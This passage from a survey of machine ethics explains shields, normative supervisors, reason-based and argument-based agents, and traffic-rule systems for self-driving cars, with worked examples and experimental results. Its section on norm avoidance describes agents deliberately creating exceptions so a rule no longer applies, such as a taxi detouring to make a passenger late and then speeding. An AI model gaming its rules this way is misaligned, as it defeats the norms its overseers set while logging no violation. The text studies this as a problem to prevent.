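1. Write the norm in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. G means "at every step", so G ¬push means that the robot never pushes anyone. The norm must be a safety specification: any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it.
2. Describe the environment with an abstract model. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect the norm, but it must include everything the real environment might do.
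3. Treat the model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. Starting with all the states in which the norm is still unbroken, a program removes any state where no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. From the states that remain, called the winning region, the agent can always avoid a violation.
4. While the agent runs, block every action that might take it out of the winning region.

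Suppose the bridge robot is heavy and slides forward one more square after it brakes. The model needs to track only whether the robot is moving and the number d of empty squares between it and the nearest person ahead. In each step the robot acts first. The person may then stay, walk away or come one square closer, but never walks into the robot.

If the robot is moving and d is 0, it will push the person even if it brakes, so the program removes that state. If d is 1, the robot can brake and stop right next to the person. If d is 2 and the robot keeps going, d falls to 1, and the person may then step closer and reduce it to 0 while the robot is still moving. The shield therefore makes the robot brake when d is 2. If d is 3, continuing reduces it to 1 at worst, which still leaves room to brake.

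| Empty squares ahead | Robot standing still | Robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | Too late |
| 1 or 2 | Stay | Brake |
| 3 or more | Stay or go | Brake or continue |

The trained policy makes every decision that the table leaves open. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next.

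The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training. If the shield replaces actions during training, designers have to decide what the agent should learn from an action it proposed but did not take. They can penalise the proposal or give it the reward the replacement earned. In either case, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

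### What a risk threshold means

A shield that assumes the worst case can block too many actions. If people in the model could cover any distance in one step, the robot could never move while anyone was ahead of it on the bridge. Probabilistic shields instead use the probability of each event and allow some risk.

One kind, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk of leading to a bad state is more than a set multiple of the safest action's risk. With a multiple of 10, the shield allows risks up to 1% when the safest action's risk is 0.1%, and up to 50% when it is 5%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a fixed threshold θ. It allows an action if the chance of a violation is at most θ, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the most dangerous states, where every action exceeds θ, it allows the least risky action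 and any others within a set margin of it.

Neither threshold limits the total risk. Suppose θ is 10% and the robot reaches two shortcuts in turn, each with an 8% chance of pushing someone. The shield allows the first because the robot could still avoid the second. It then allows the second because it ignores the risk already taken. The total risk of pushing someone is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) makes this criticism of δ-shields and concludes that whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent has already done.

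The same paper proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and be maximally permissive. Suppose the limit is 10%, the robot is equally likely to reach the left or the right bridge, and a shortcut on either bridge has a 16% chance of pushing someone. Allowing the shortcut on one bridge gives a total risk of 8%, but allowing it on both gives 16%. The shield can therefore allow the shortcut on either bridge but not both, and safety alone doesn't determine which. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a limit on total risk by adding to each state a number that tracks how much risk is still allowed. The method requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety.

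Large models also force designers to look only a short way ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) calculated risks over 10 steps in the game *Pac-Man* and in a simulated warehouse, so its calculations left out later dangers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In navigation tests, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agent did its task equally well. However, the network's estimates come from experience, so they don't provide the guarantee that a complete model would.

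### A supervisor that reasons about norms

Temporal logic suits simple prohibitions, but ethical norms often have exceptions, and some apply only after a violation. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues therefore built a normative supervisor that uses defeasible deontic logic (*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, 2022). They tested it on *Pac-Man*, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done with their two policies. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze before a ghost catches it. Eating a power pellet makes the two ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each.

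The main norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. Other rules define what counts as eating one. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost is on the square to the north or next to that square, since the ghost might move there too. At each step, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts, and a theorem prover derives which moves the norms forbid. The trained policy then picks the best remaining move. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average. Because the reasoning happens during the game, people can change the norms without recomputing a shield or retraining the agent.

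If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad ones. It assumes each move in turn and scores it as the number of rules applied minus the number defeated. The policy then chooses among the moves with the highest score. The score doesn't weigh rules by importance, so breaking one serious norm can score better than breaking two trivial ones, unless the designers write the rules to prevent it.

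Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent for 250 games without any norms, then tested it for 1,000 games under each set:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 790, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts, but any are allowed after the first violation | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
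| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the rule governed the agent's behaviour, because obeying it lowered the agent's score. Eating about 1,700 fewer ghosts accounts for 340 of the 398 points lost per game. Another agent, whose training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, ate only 67 ghosts without a supervisor and 20 with one. That comparison is weaker evidence, because this agent already avoided ghosts.

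Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only this trap and a blocked dead end leave Pac-Man without a permitted move. The supervisor doesn't prevent these traps because it checks only one move at a time. A shield would look further ahead, but if it assumed the worst about the ghosts' movements, it might have to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets altogether.

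*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an earlier version of the work, describes a gap in the rules. Pac-Man could eat a protected blue ghost if both entered a power pellet's square at the same moment, because the ghost became scared only after Pac-Man had chosen its move, so no rule forbade it. Adding a norm against entering dangerous squares eliminated violations in a test of 100 games. But in the later test of 1,000 games, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without this norm.

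Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts under the plain ban. When the norms allowed it to eat any ghost after a first violation, it broke the rule 55 times. Neufeld and colleagues think the points from later ghosts drew the agent into situations where it could not avoid a violation. They may be right, but chance could also explain a difference this small.

The supervisor can also handle duties that arise from a violation, like those in Chisholm's puzzle. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. With this norm, the supervisor recommended stopping in a recorded situation where Pac-Man was trapped and every move was forbidden. The design doesn't depend on one logic, since *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming.

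### A policy that does not expect the filter

Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, but it won only 13.9% of games when the norms forbade eating them. This was because putting the squares with pellets off limits created new dead ends where ghosts could trap it, and because its policy had learned routes through those squares. When the supervisor blocked the best move, the second-best was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man stayed where it was until the situation changed or a ghost ate it.

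Dargasz isolated this problem in a version of the bridge world with two bridges. A person who never moves blocks the left one, which is on the robot's shortest route. One robot trained without a shield and learned to go straight through the person. When the shield was then switched on, it kept trying to enter the left bridge and made 0 deliveries in 1,000 episodes. Another robot trained with the shield on, learned to use the right bridge, and made 1,000 deliveries. Neither robot pushed anyone with the shield on, so a test that counted only violations would have rated them equally good.

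This shield was itself a trained network that blocked an action if its estimate of the danger exceeded 0.8. The result therefore shows the effect of training with a filter, but does not prove that the filter would catch every push.

Training under a filter can also go wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out that a learner behind an ordinary shield receives no information about the rejected actions, so it updates its policy as if it had chosen only safe ones itself. The paper's method instead feeds the probability that each action is safe into the learning process, which also lets it account for noisy sensors. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the normative supervisor during training, in a miniature *Pac-Man* with one ghost. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024)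 added a way to count violations so that such training could cover more kinds of norms.

These remedies lose part of a filter's appeal, because a policy that has adapted to one set of norms may fail again if the norms change, until somebody retrains it.

### Why duties to act are harder

A robot can obey a ban on pushing by standing still, so at least one safe action usually remains after filtering. But a duty to rescue requires progress towards a goal, and blocking actions does not ensure that progress.

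Dargasz explains the difference with a case in which people in the water cannot get out alone but do not drown. The robot ought to rescue them eventually. It could still do so however long it has delayed, so no finite record of its behaviour proves a violation. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a liveness property, in contrast to the safety properties that shields enforce. Nothing ever justifies blocking the next delivery, so a shield would let the robot postpone the rescue forever.

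A deadline turns the duty to rescue into a safety property. Suppose a person can stay afloat for 20 steps and a rescue takes 8. A shield that interferes as little as possible would let the robot wait for 12 steps, then block everything except the quickest rescue. The shield would then be controlling the robot, and a single delay that the model left out would be fatal. If someone might fall in 25 steps from the robot, the shield would have to keep the robot closer to the water at all times, which could prevent it from doing its job. Dargasz therefore uses the shield only for the ban on pushing and hands control to a separately trained rescue policy when someone needs help.

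### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the real environment behaves in ways the abstract model allows. In the bridge example, the model assumes that people cover at most one square per step. Suppose the robot is moving with three empty squares between it and a person, and the shield lets it continue. The gap falls to two squares, and if the person then runs two squares towards the robot, the robot can no longer avoid a push.

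The shield may also stop protecting people after an observation contradicts its model. Alshiekh and colleagues set up the game so that any such observation counts as a win for the agent, since a shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. In their main example, which controls the water level in a tank, they merge all these cases into one state that the agent can never lose from, so the shield no longer blocks any action there. Designers could instead have the robot stop when an observation contradicts the model, though a person the camera misses would not trigger the stop.

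Designers can allow for faster people, but the robot then has to keep a greater distance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples of the environment's behaviour to estimate a range for each probability, then builds a shield that is safe for every value in the range. With high confidence, the shield is then safe in the real environment too. In the experiments, the agent earned more reward when more samples were used. The samples must still represent the place where the agent will work, so data collected on quiet mornings would be of little use for a crowded bridge.

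### Correcting an action by degrees

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that adjusts actions instead of allowing or blocking them. If the policy proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

|u − u₀|² + η Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ(u)).

The first term keeps u close to the proposal. In the second, φᵢ(u) is negative if u violates norm i, αᵢ is the norm's weight, and η sets the overall strength of the correction. Batzorig and colleagues intend this for norms that are hard to state as strict rules, such as privacy and fairness.

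A partial correction can leave an action that still breaks the rule. Suppose the robot proposes a speed of 1 metre per second where the limit is 0.4, so that φ(u) = 0.4 − u, and φ has a weight of 1. If η is 0.8, the filter reduces the speed only to 0.6. To bring the speed down to the limit, η must be at least 1.2, and a faster proposed speed would require a higher η.

The evidence so far comes from small simulations. In the main one, four agents moved towards separate goals in a shared space for 200 episodes. The filter reduced the share of time steps in which agents came too close to each other from 18.7% to 2.4%, but it also lowered the task completion rate from 96.4% to 91.5%. A version that considered each agent's own norms but not the distances between agents only reduced the share of time steps with agents too close to 17.9%. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared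 the method with shielded reinforcement learning. The simulations also did not test privacy or fairness, where a graded correction would have the clearest advantage over a shield.

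## Agents that derive duties from reasons and arguments

A filter can enforce a duty only after something has determined which duty applies. For the *Pac-Man* supervisor, people wrote every rule and exception before the game began. Baum and colleagues proposed a robot that starts with no rules and learns them from corrections that include what it should have done and why. Dargasz built this robot and tested it on the bridge.

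### From two facts to one duty

The robot reasons with a default logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. A default theory contains facts about the situation, default rules, and a priority order. A default rule X → Y means that X is a reason for doing Y. The priority order ranks some rules above others and can leave some pairs unranked.

On the bridge, the facts are B (a person is on the bridge), D (a person is drowning) and, in the hard case, that the robot can't fulfil both of its duties at once. There are two rules:

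- δ₁: B → N, where N is the duty to push nobody.
- δ₂: D → R, where R is the duty to rescue.

To find the binding duty, the program considers each set S of rules that the robot might act on. Given S, a rule is triggered if its "if" part follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S. It is conflicted if the facts and those conclusions contradict its own conclusion. It is defeated if the conclusion of a triggered rule of higher priority contradicts its own. A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. S is a "proper scenario" if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given S.

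| Rules in S | Binding rules if δ₁ and δ₂ are unranked | Binding rules if δ₂ outranks δ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | None |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | None |

Without a ranking, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper, since each set matches its own binding rules. The robot picks one at random so that a tie doesn't leave it standing still. If δ₂ outranks δ₁, only {δ₂} is proper. Rescue is then the binding duty, even if the robot has to push someone to get there. When the duties don't clash, both rules are binding and the robot must fulfil both duties.

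The robot has to work out for itself whether the duties conflict. It lists the actions that conform to each duty, and the duties conflict if no action is on both lists. Every action that the filter classifies as safe conforms to the ban on pushing. Only the next step that the robot's rescue network selects conforms to the duty to rescue, because Dargasz assumes that the robot owes the drowning person its best effort. Under this assumption, waiting one step for the bridge to clear counts as a failure to rescue whenever the network selects a move instead.

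### Learning the rules from a judge

After each action, a "moral judge" can return a duty and the reason for it. Suppose the robot carries on with its delivery while someone is drowning, and the judge returns the duty to rescue (R) and the reason that someone is drowning (D). The robot then adds the rule D → R and ranks it above every rule it was acting on at the time. If it was holding back to avoid pushing the person on the bridge, this one correction makes it put rescue above not pushing in all later conflicts.

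The binding duties then determine what controls the robot. A duty to act, such as R, puts a network trained for that task in control, while a prohibition only switches on the filter.

In the experiments, the judge was a program with its own fixed rules. Dargasz wants people to take over this role, perhaps with advice from ethicists, and acknowledges that someone must first decide whose judgement should count. The printed learning procedure also handles disagreement between judges badly, because it adds rankings and never withdraws any. If one judge taught the robot to put rescue first and another then objected to a push, each rule would outrank the other and so defeat it. The only proper scenario would be the empty set, and the robot would recognise no duty in a conflict.

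### A thousand episodes each

The main test used a seven-by-seven grid. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the southern shore to a spot where they always fell into the water. The robot could not observe how long a person would stay afloat. Dargasz trained the robot's networks separately, and then the judge corrected the robot for 100 episodes, teaching it to put rescue first.

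For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot by ethical embedding, which adds the moral rewards to the delivery reward with a weight large enough to put ethics first. Each robot then completed 1,000 test episodes:

| | Reason-based robot | Reward-weighted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

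The reason-based robot detected a conflict in 44 episodes and never pushed anyone when there was no conflict. It therefore did exactly what its rules required, but the robot without readable rules did better.

One cause was the definition of a conflict. In this simulation, there was time to let the person on the bridge move on and still make the rescue. The reward-weighted robot learned to wait because, with a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step reduces the reward for a rescue by at most a tenth, while a push brings a penalty as large as the whole reward. The reason-based robot could not weigh the delay against the push, because the delay already counted as breaking the higher duty. The other robot's record shows that a short wait could satisfy both duties, so these were dilemmas mainly because the reason-based robot's definition of a rescue allowed no delay.

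The reward-weighted robot also learned where the second person would fall, and it went there and waited before delivering its package. The reason-based robot had no reason to rescue anyone until D was true, and it often finished its delivery first, which ended the episode before the person fell. This explains the difference between 631 and 874. The reason-based robot rescued someone in every episode where the simulation recorded a fall.

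Dargasz regards both advantages as overfitting because they depend on how long people float and where they fall in one particular simulation. A robot in a real town couldn't rely on either. This is a good objection to standing guard at a memorised square, but a weaker one to waiting, since a robot could often tell from its observations whether the person ahead is about to move.

Because both robots put moral duties strictly above the delivery, they can pass up a convenient delivery even when a rescue is not urgent. In another simulation, the person in the water could not climb out but was in no danger of drowning. The robot could have delivered its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but both robots took the shortest one. When the reward-weighted robot started next to the delivery square, it even walked around that square, probably because delivering had always ended the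 episode during training, and with it the chance to rescue the person.

### What carries over to a changed world

Dargasz argues that the reason-based robot generalises better, because its priorities don't depend on the details of one environment. To test this, she made the dangers random. A collision now pushed the person off the bridge half the time, and someone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. Every episode started with the robot already facing the dilemma.

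| Chance of drowning per step | Episodes with a rescue, out of 1,000 | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot put rescue first throughout. Dargasz counts this as a merit, because a reward-weighted agent might reverse its priorities when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, a change with no moral significance. But the robot also put rescue first at 30%, when it was still pushing people in 45% of episodes to attempt rescues that mostly failed. Dargasz concedes that a robot should in principle be able to take such odds into account. The test left out the reward-weighted robot because its method did not suit random environments. The results therefore show that the reason-based robot is consistent, but not that it does better than the reward-weighted one.

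Two other changes allow a direct comparison. In one, Dargasz moved the place where people fall in from the southern shore to the bridge. In the other, a person who had been standing on the left of two bridges moved to the right one. Neither robot received any new training at first:

| Change | Reason-based robot | Reward-weighted robot |
|---|---|---|
| New place for falls | Rescues in 99 of 396 episodes with a fall, 0 pushes | Rescues in 61 of 791 episodes with a fall, 7 pushes |
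| Person on the other bridge | 438 pushes, 1,000 deliveries | 195 pushes, 477 deliveries |

After the first change, the reason-based robot correctly derived the duty to rescue but then usually went to the old spot. After the second, it had the correct rule against pushing, but its filter had learned that the right bridge was safe. The robot pushed more than twice as many people as its competitor and never detected a conflict.

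The better evidence for the reason-based robot's design comes from repairing it after changes. After the first change, only its rescue network needed retraining, while the reward-weighted robot needed a new ethical weight and a completely new policy. The second change was harder to repair. A new filter stopped the reason-based robot from pushing anyone, but its delivery network kept heading for the blocked bridge. Deliveries fell to 586, and that network needed retraining too. On a larger grid with three bridges, the reason-based robot still worked well, but the search for the reward-weighted robot's ethical weight exceeded its two-hour limit.

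The robot's behaviour could depart from what the judge meant even in the world it trained in. The judge meant N to require the robot to stay off the bridge, or stop if already on it, while anyone else was there. The filter had learned only to avoid knocking people into the water, so the robot still walked up to people on the bridge. The judge meant R to require the robot to rescue whoever fell in first before anyone else. The rescue network got its reward once nobody was left in the water, so it sent the robot to the nearest person, whom the robot had sometimes just pushed in.

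The judge kept sending corrections, but the robot disregarded them because it already had both rules in the right order. More corrections would not have helped, because they change the rules but not the networks. Comparing the robot's rules with the judge's would have shown complete agreement.

### A governor for other kinds of agent

A later paper from the same group, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), proposes a version that can enclose almost any AI agent. In GRACE, a moral module applies ranked default rules to the situation and derives which kinds of action are permitted, such as "report a risk of harm". A decision module contains the original agent and chooses a specific action of a permitted kind. A guard checks that action before the agent carries it out, and can block it. An outside adviser, such as an expert committee,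 corrects the moral module the way the judge corrected the robot.

Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that runs on a language model and starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message reveals where the patient will be, which triggers the privacy rule, so the assistant protects the information and does nothing else. The adviser responds that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that applied at the time.

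The patient then sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting now outranks privacy, but it has no ranking against the patient's wishes because the two had never conflicted before. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the request. The decision module chooses between them, and may consider how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. If it chooses to call, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

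The readable rules thus leave the most serious decision in the example to the language model, which nobody can inspect, until an adviser notices the gap and ranks the two rules. Anyone reading the rules can find the unranked pair beforehand. Jahn and colleagues also see an advantage in letting the decision module use its estimates of risk, which the robot on the bridge could not do when its duties conflicted.

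Jahn and colleagues cite two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They report no measurements from either. They are developing a full implementation. They plan to measure how much the moral module slows an agent down or impairs its work, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well the system takes advice from real people.

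### Advisers that argue

A single ranking works if only one party judges the robot's behavior. When a company, its customers and the police all have a stake in it, they may accept the same norm but disagree about its exceptions. Some systems therefore represent the parties' cases as arguments that attack one another.

AJAR, one of two earlier designs of this kind that Alcaraz describes, gives each moral value its own judge. The judge holds arguments for and against the agent's last action, and arguments can attack one another. If p arguments in favour and c against survive these attacks, the judge can give a reward of p / (p + c), or ½ if p and c are both 0. For environmental sustainability, for example, "high emissions" counts against a device, but "not often switched on" attacks that argument. If only these two apply, the reward is ½ instead of 0. AJAR combines the judges' rewards with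 the reward for the task, so a large enough task reward can outweigh them.

Before an agent acts, Jiminy determines which actions are permitted. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a program that stores their norms and arguments. In a smart home, the stakeholders might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' existing arguments settle which actions are permitted. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and knowledge. If that also fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder's view prevails in the given context.

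Alcaraz built π-NoCCHIO from parts of both designs and Neufeld's norm-guided learner. Its avatars debate one norm at a time, and only after the agent has acted, so they don't have to predict consequences. One of the norms forbids an autonomous taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar contributes the first two attacks below, and the law enforcement avatar the others:

- "The vehicle is a taxi" attacks the ban, because taxis have to pick people up.
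- "Not in service" attacks "the vehicle is a taxi".
- "A parking spot is near" attacks "the vehicle is a taxi".
- "This is a high-speed road" attacks "the vehicle is a taxi".

The program leaves out any argument that the facts don't support. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose a taxi in service stops on a city street near an almost empty car park. Nothing attacks "a parking spot is near", so the program accepts it and rejects the exception for taxis. The ban on stopping therefore applies, and the taxi has violated it. Without the car park, the program would accept the exception and the stop would be legal.

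The taxi learns from these verdicts under strict priority, with violations ranked above reward. In Alcaraz's illustration, a customer is waiting beside the road, near a car park:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. A more tolerant version treats small differences in expected violations as ties.

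The tests took place in a small grid town where the taxi had to collect a passenger and take them to a building. Norms restricted speeding, stopping on the road and driving on the pavement. Driving fast halved the penalty for each step, so the taxi had an incentive to speed. In the basic version of the town, it quickly learned to avoid violations and came close to 79, the highest reward possible without any. Both versions of the taxi used the same arguments, so comparing them tests how the taxi selects its actions, not whether the debate works better than a simple list of exceptions.

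After training, designers can remove the avatars, which may contain a company's confidential information, and reconnect them if investigators need to examine an accident. Without the avatars, the taxi follows only the estimates it learned from the arguments, and nothing checks whether those estimates are still right in a situation that training did not cover.

### Getting around a norm

In π-NoCCHIO, a norm has no force in situations where its condition isn't met or an accepted argument defeats it. Norm avoidance means bringing about such a situation instead of complying. Suppose a taxi on a country road may exceed the speed limit if its passenger is late. The taxi could make a detour to earn another fare, which would make the passenger late, and then speed.

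Putting norms strictly above the task doesn't prevent norm avoidance, because no violation takes place. If complying from the start is worth 60 to a taxi and taking a detour before speeding is worth 80, the taxi takes the detour, since neither option violates a norm. Alcaraz lists norm avoidance among the weaknesses of Neufeld's learner and regards it as a problem for norm-following agents in general.

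Designers could try to write better exceptions, for instance by excluding delays the taxi caused. Alcaraz does not think careful drafting is enough, because conceptual flaws in computing have often gone unnoticed. Examples include biased data and numbers too large for the memory set aside for them.

A more general remedy has to depend on why the agent created an exception to a norm. A rule that kept the norm in force whenever the agent created the exception would apply to the taxi, but also to an ambulance that may speed only with a patient on board. The ambulance creates its exception by collecting the patient, which it should do. If it picked up a healthy passer-by just to be allowed to speed, that would be avoidance.

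Alcaraz proposes several remedies for reinforcement learning and tests them in small decision problems that differ in three respects:

- Either the agent or something outside its control lifts the norm.
- A route to the goal that complies with every norm may or may not exist.
- The agent may have a second goal that it can't reach without lifting the norm, as the ambulance does.

The tests compare the remedies with one another and with an existing norm-following agent. Alcaraz presents the work as a first step towards preventing avoidance without blocking acceptable behaviour, and leaves formal guarantees for later. Until such remedies are reliable, an inspector can't detect avoidance just by counting violations, because the taxi commits none whether it drives within the limit or makes its passenger late. The inspector would also have to check which argument lifted the ban and what the taxi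 did to make that argument true.

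## Traffic rules and risk limits in self-driving cars

Explicit norms have come closest to everyday use in self-driving cars. Traffic law is already written down, and at least one company carries passengers in driverless cars that check a neural network's plans before acting on them. But the law rarely specifies how many metres a car must leave in front of it, or how much danger it may impose on a cyclist to save time. Anyone who programs the rules has to choose numbers for both, and these numbers determine much of the car's behaviour.

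### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that road tests alone could show a car to be safe. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and showing that a car was a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Developers would have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

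No car can promise never to be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause one. It interprets the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others, through five rules:

- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
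- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. For a car travelling at speed v behind another travelling at speed u, it is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car guarantees to brake at b or harder, and assumes that the front car will brake no harder than B.

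Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², the minimum falls to about 24 metres. The contested judgement is therefore how to set the parameters. A higher B allows for harder braking by the front car, but it also makes the rear car drive more cautiously. In the extreme case, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, which here means a gap of 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

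When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for *ρ* seconds. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The paper proves by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than *B* and doesn't reverse. The car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so the check stays manageable in heavy traffic.

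*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for following and braking in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The proof therefore covers physical movement, which the model checking of aircraft and robots left out. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translated RSS into deontic logic as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

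### Breaking one rule to keep another

A car also has to stay in its lane, obey speed limits and make progress, and it can't always do all three. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy handled such conflicts in its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit, so a car with a good reason to speed will still do so as briefly as possible.

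A rulebook ranks these rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can either stay in its lane and crash or swerve across a double solid line and hit nothing. The rule against collisions outranks the rule about the line, so the car swerves.

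Now suppose an oncoming vehicle is in the other lane. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those caused by somebody else. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. But with only these two rules, the car would choose a severe crash that was somebody else's fault over a slight one that was its own. Designers who object to this can rank a rule about injuries above both, such as the paper's example of a rule that scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

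If a rulebook doesn't rank the rules on clearance and lane-keeping, a car may either pass a parked van closely within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The planner needs a complete ranking, though, so developers have to rank these rules before the car drives. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate.

### Sharing out risk

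Rulebooks compare outcomes, but a car usually has to choose between paths whose outcomes are uncertain. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that compares the risks each path would impose on everyone nearby. A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the masses, the speeds, and the angle and area of impact, using a model fitted to US crash data. It excludes age and gender by design.

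The planner first sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no other path is available. For example, it won't overtake a cyclist dangerously if it can stay behind. It then takes the path with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no path meets the standard, only risk counts. The cost of risk is

J = w₁J_B + w₂J_E + w₃J_M − w₁J_R.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are for the designers to choose, and each term expresses a principle:

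- J_B is the average risk per road user.
- J_E is the average difference between two road users' risks, so it favours equality.
- J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and gives priority to the worst-off.
- J_R discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road, but never ignores it completely.

The maximum acceptable risk is the fifth principle. The weights matter as much as the principles do. Take three ways of passing a cyclist, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, nobody at fault and the same greatest possible harm on each path:

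| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Further out | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Close, and also risky for the passenger | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

The planner moves further out, which protects the cyclist at some risk to the passenger. But if something blocks that path, the third path scores better than the first under the formula, even though it endangers the passenger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this example, the problem disappears if w₁ is more than twice w₂, and if w₁ is also less than ten times w₂, the planner still moves further out when it can.

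Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. One was a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk, and the other ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower than with the selfish planner, though the researchers give no percentage in the text. In return, the car's own risk rose by a smaller amount.

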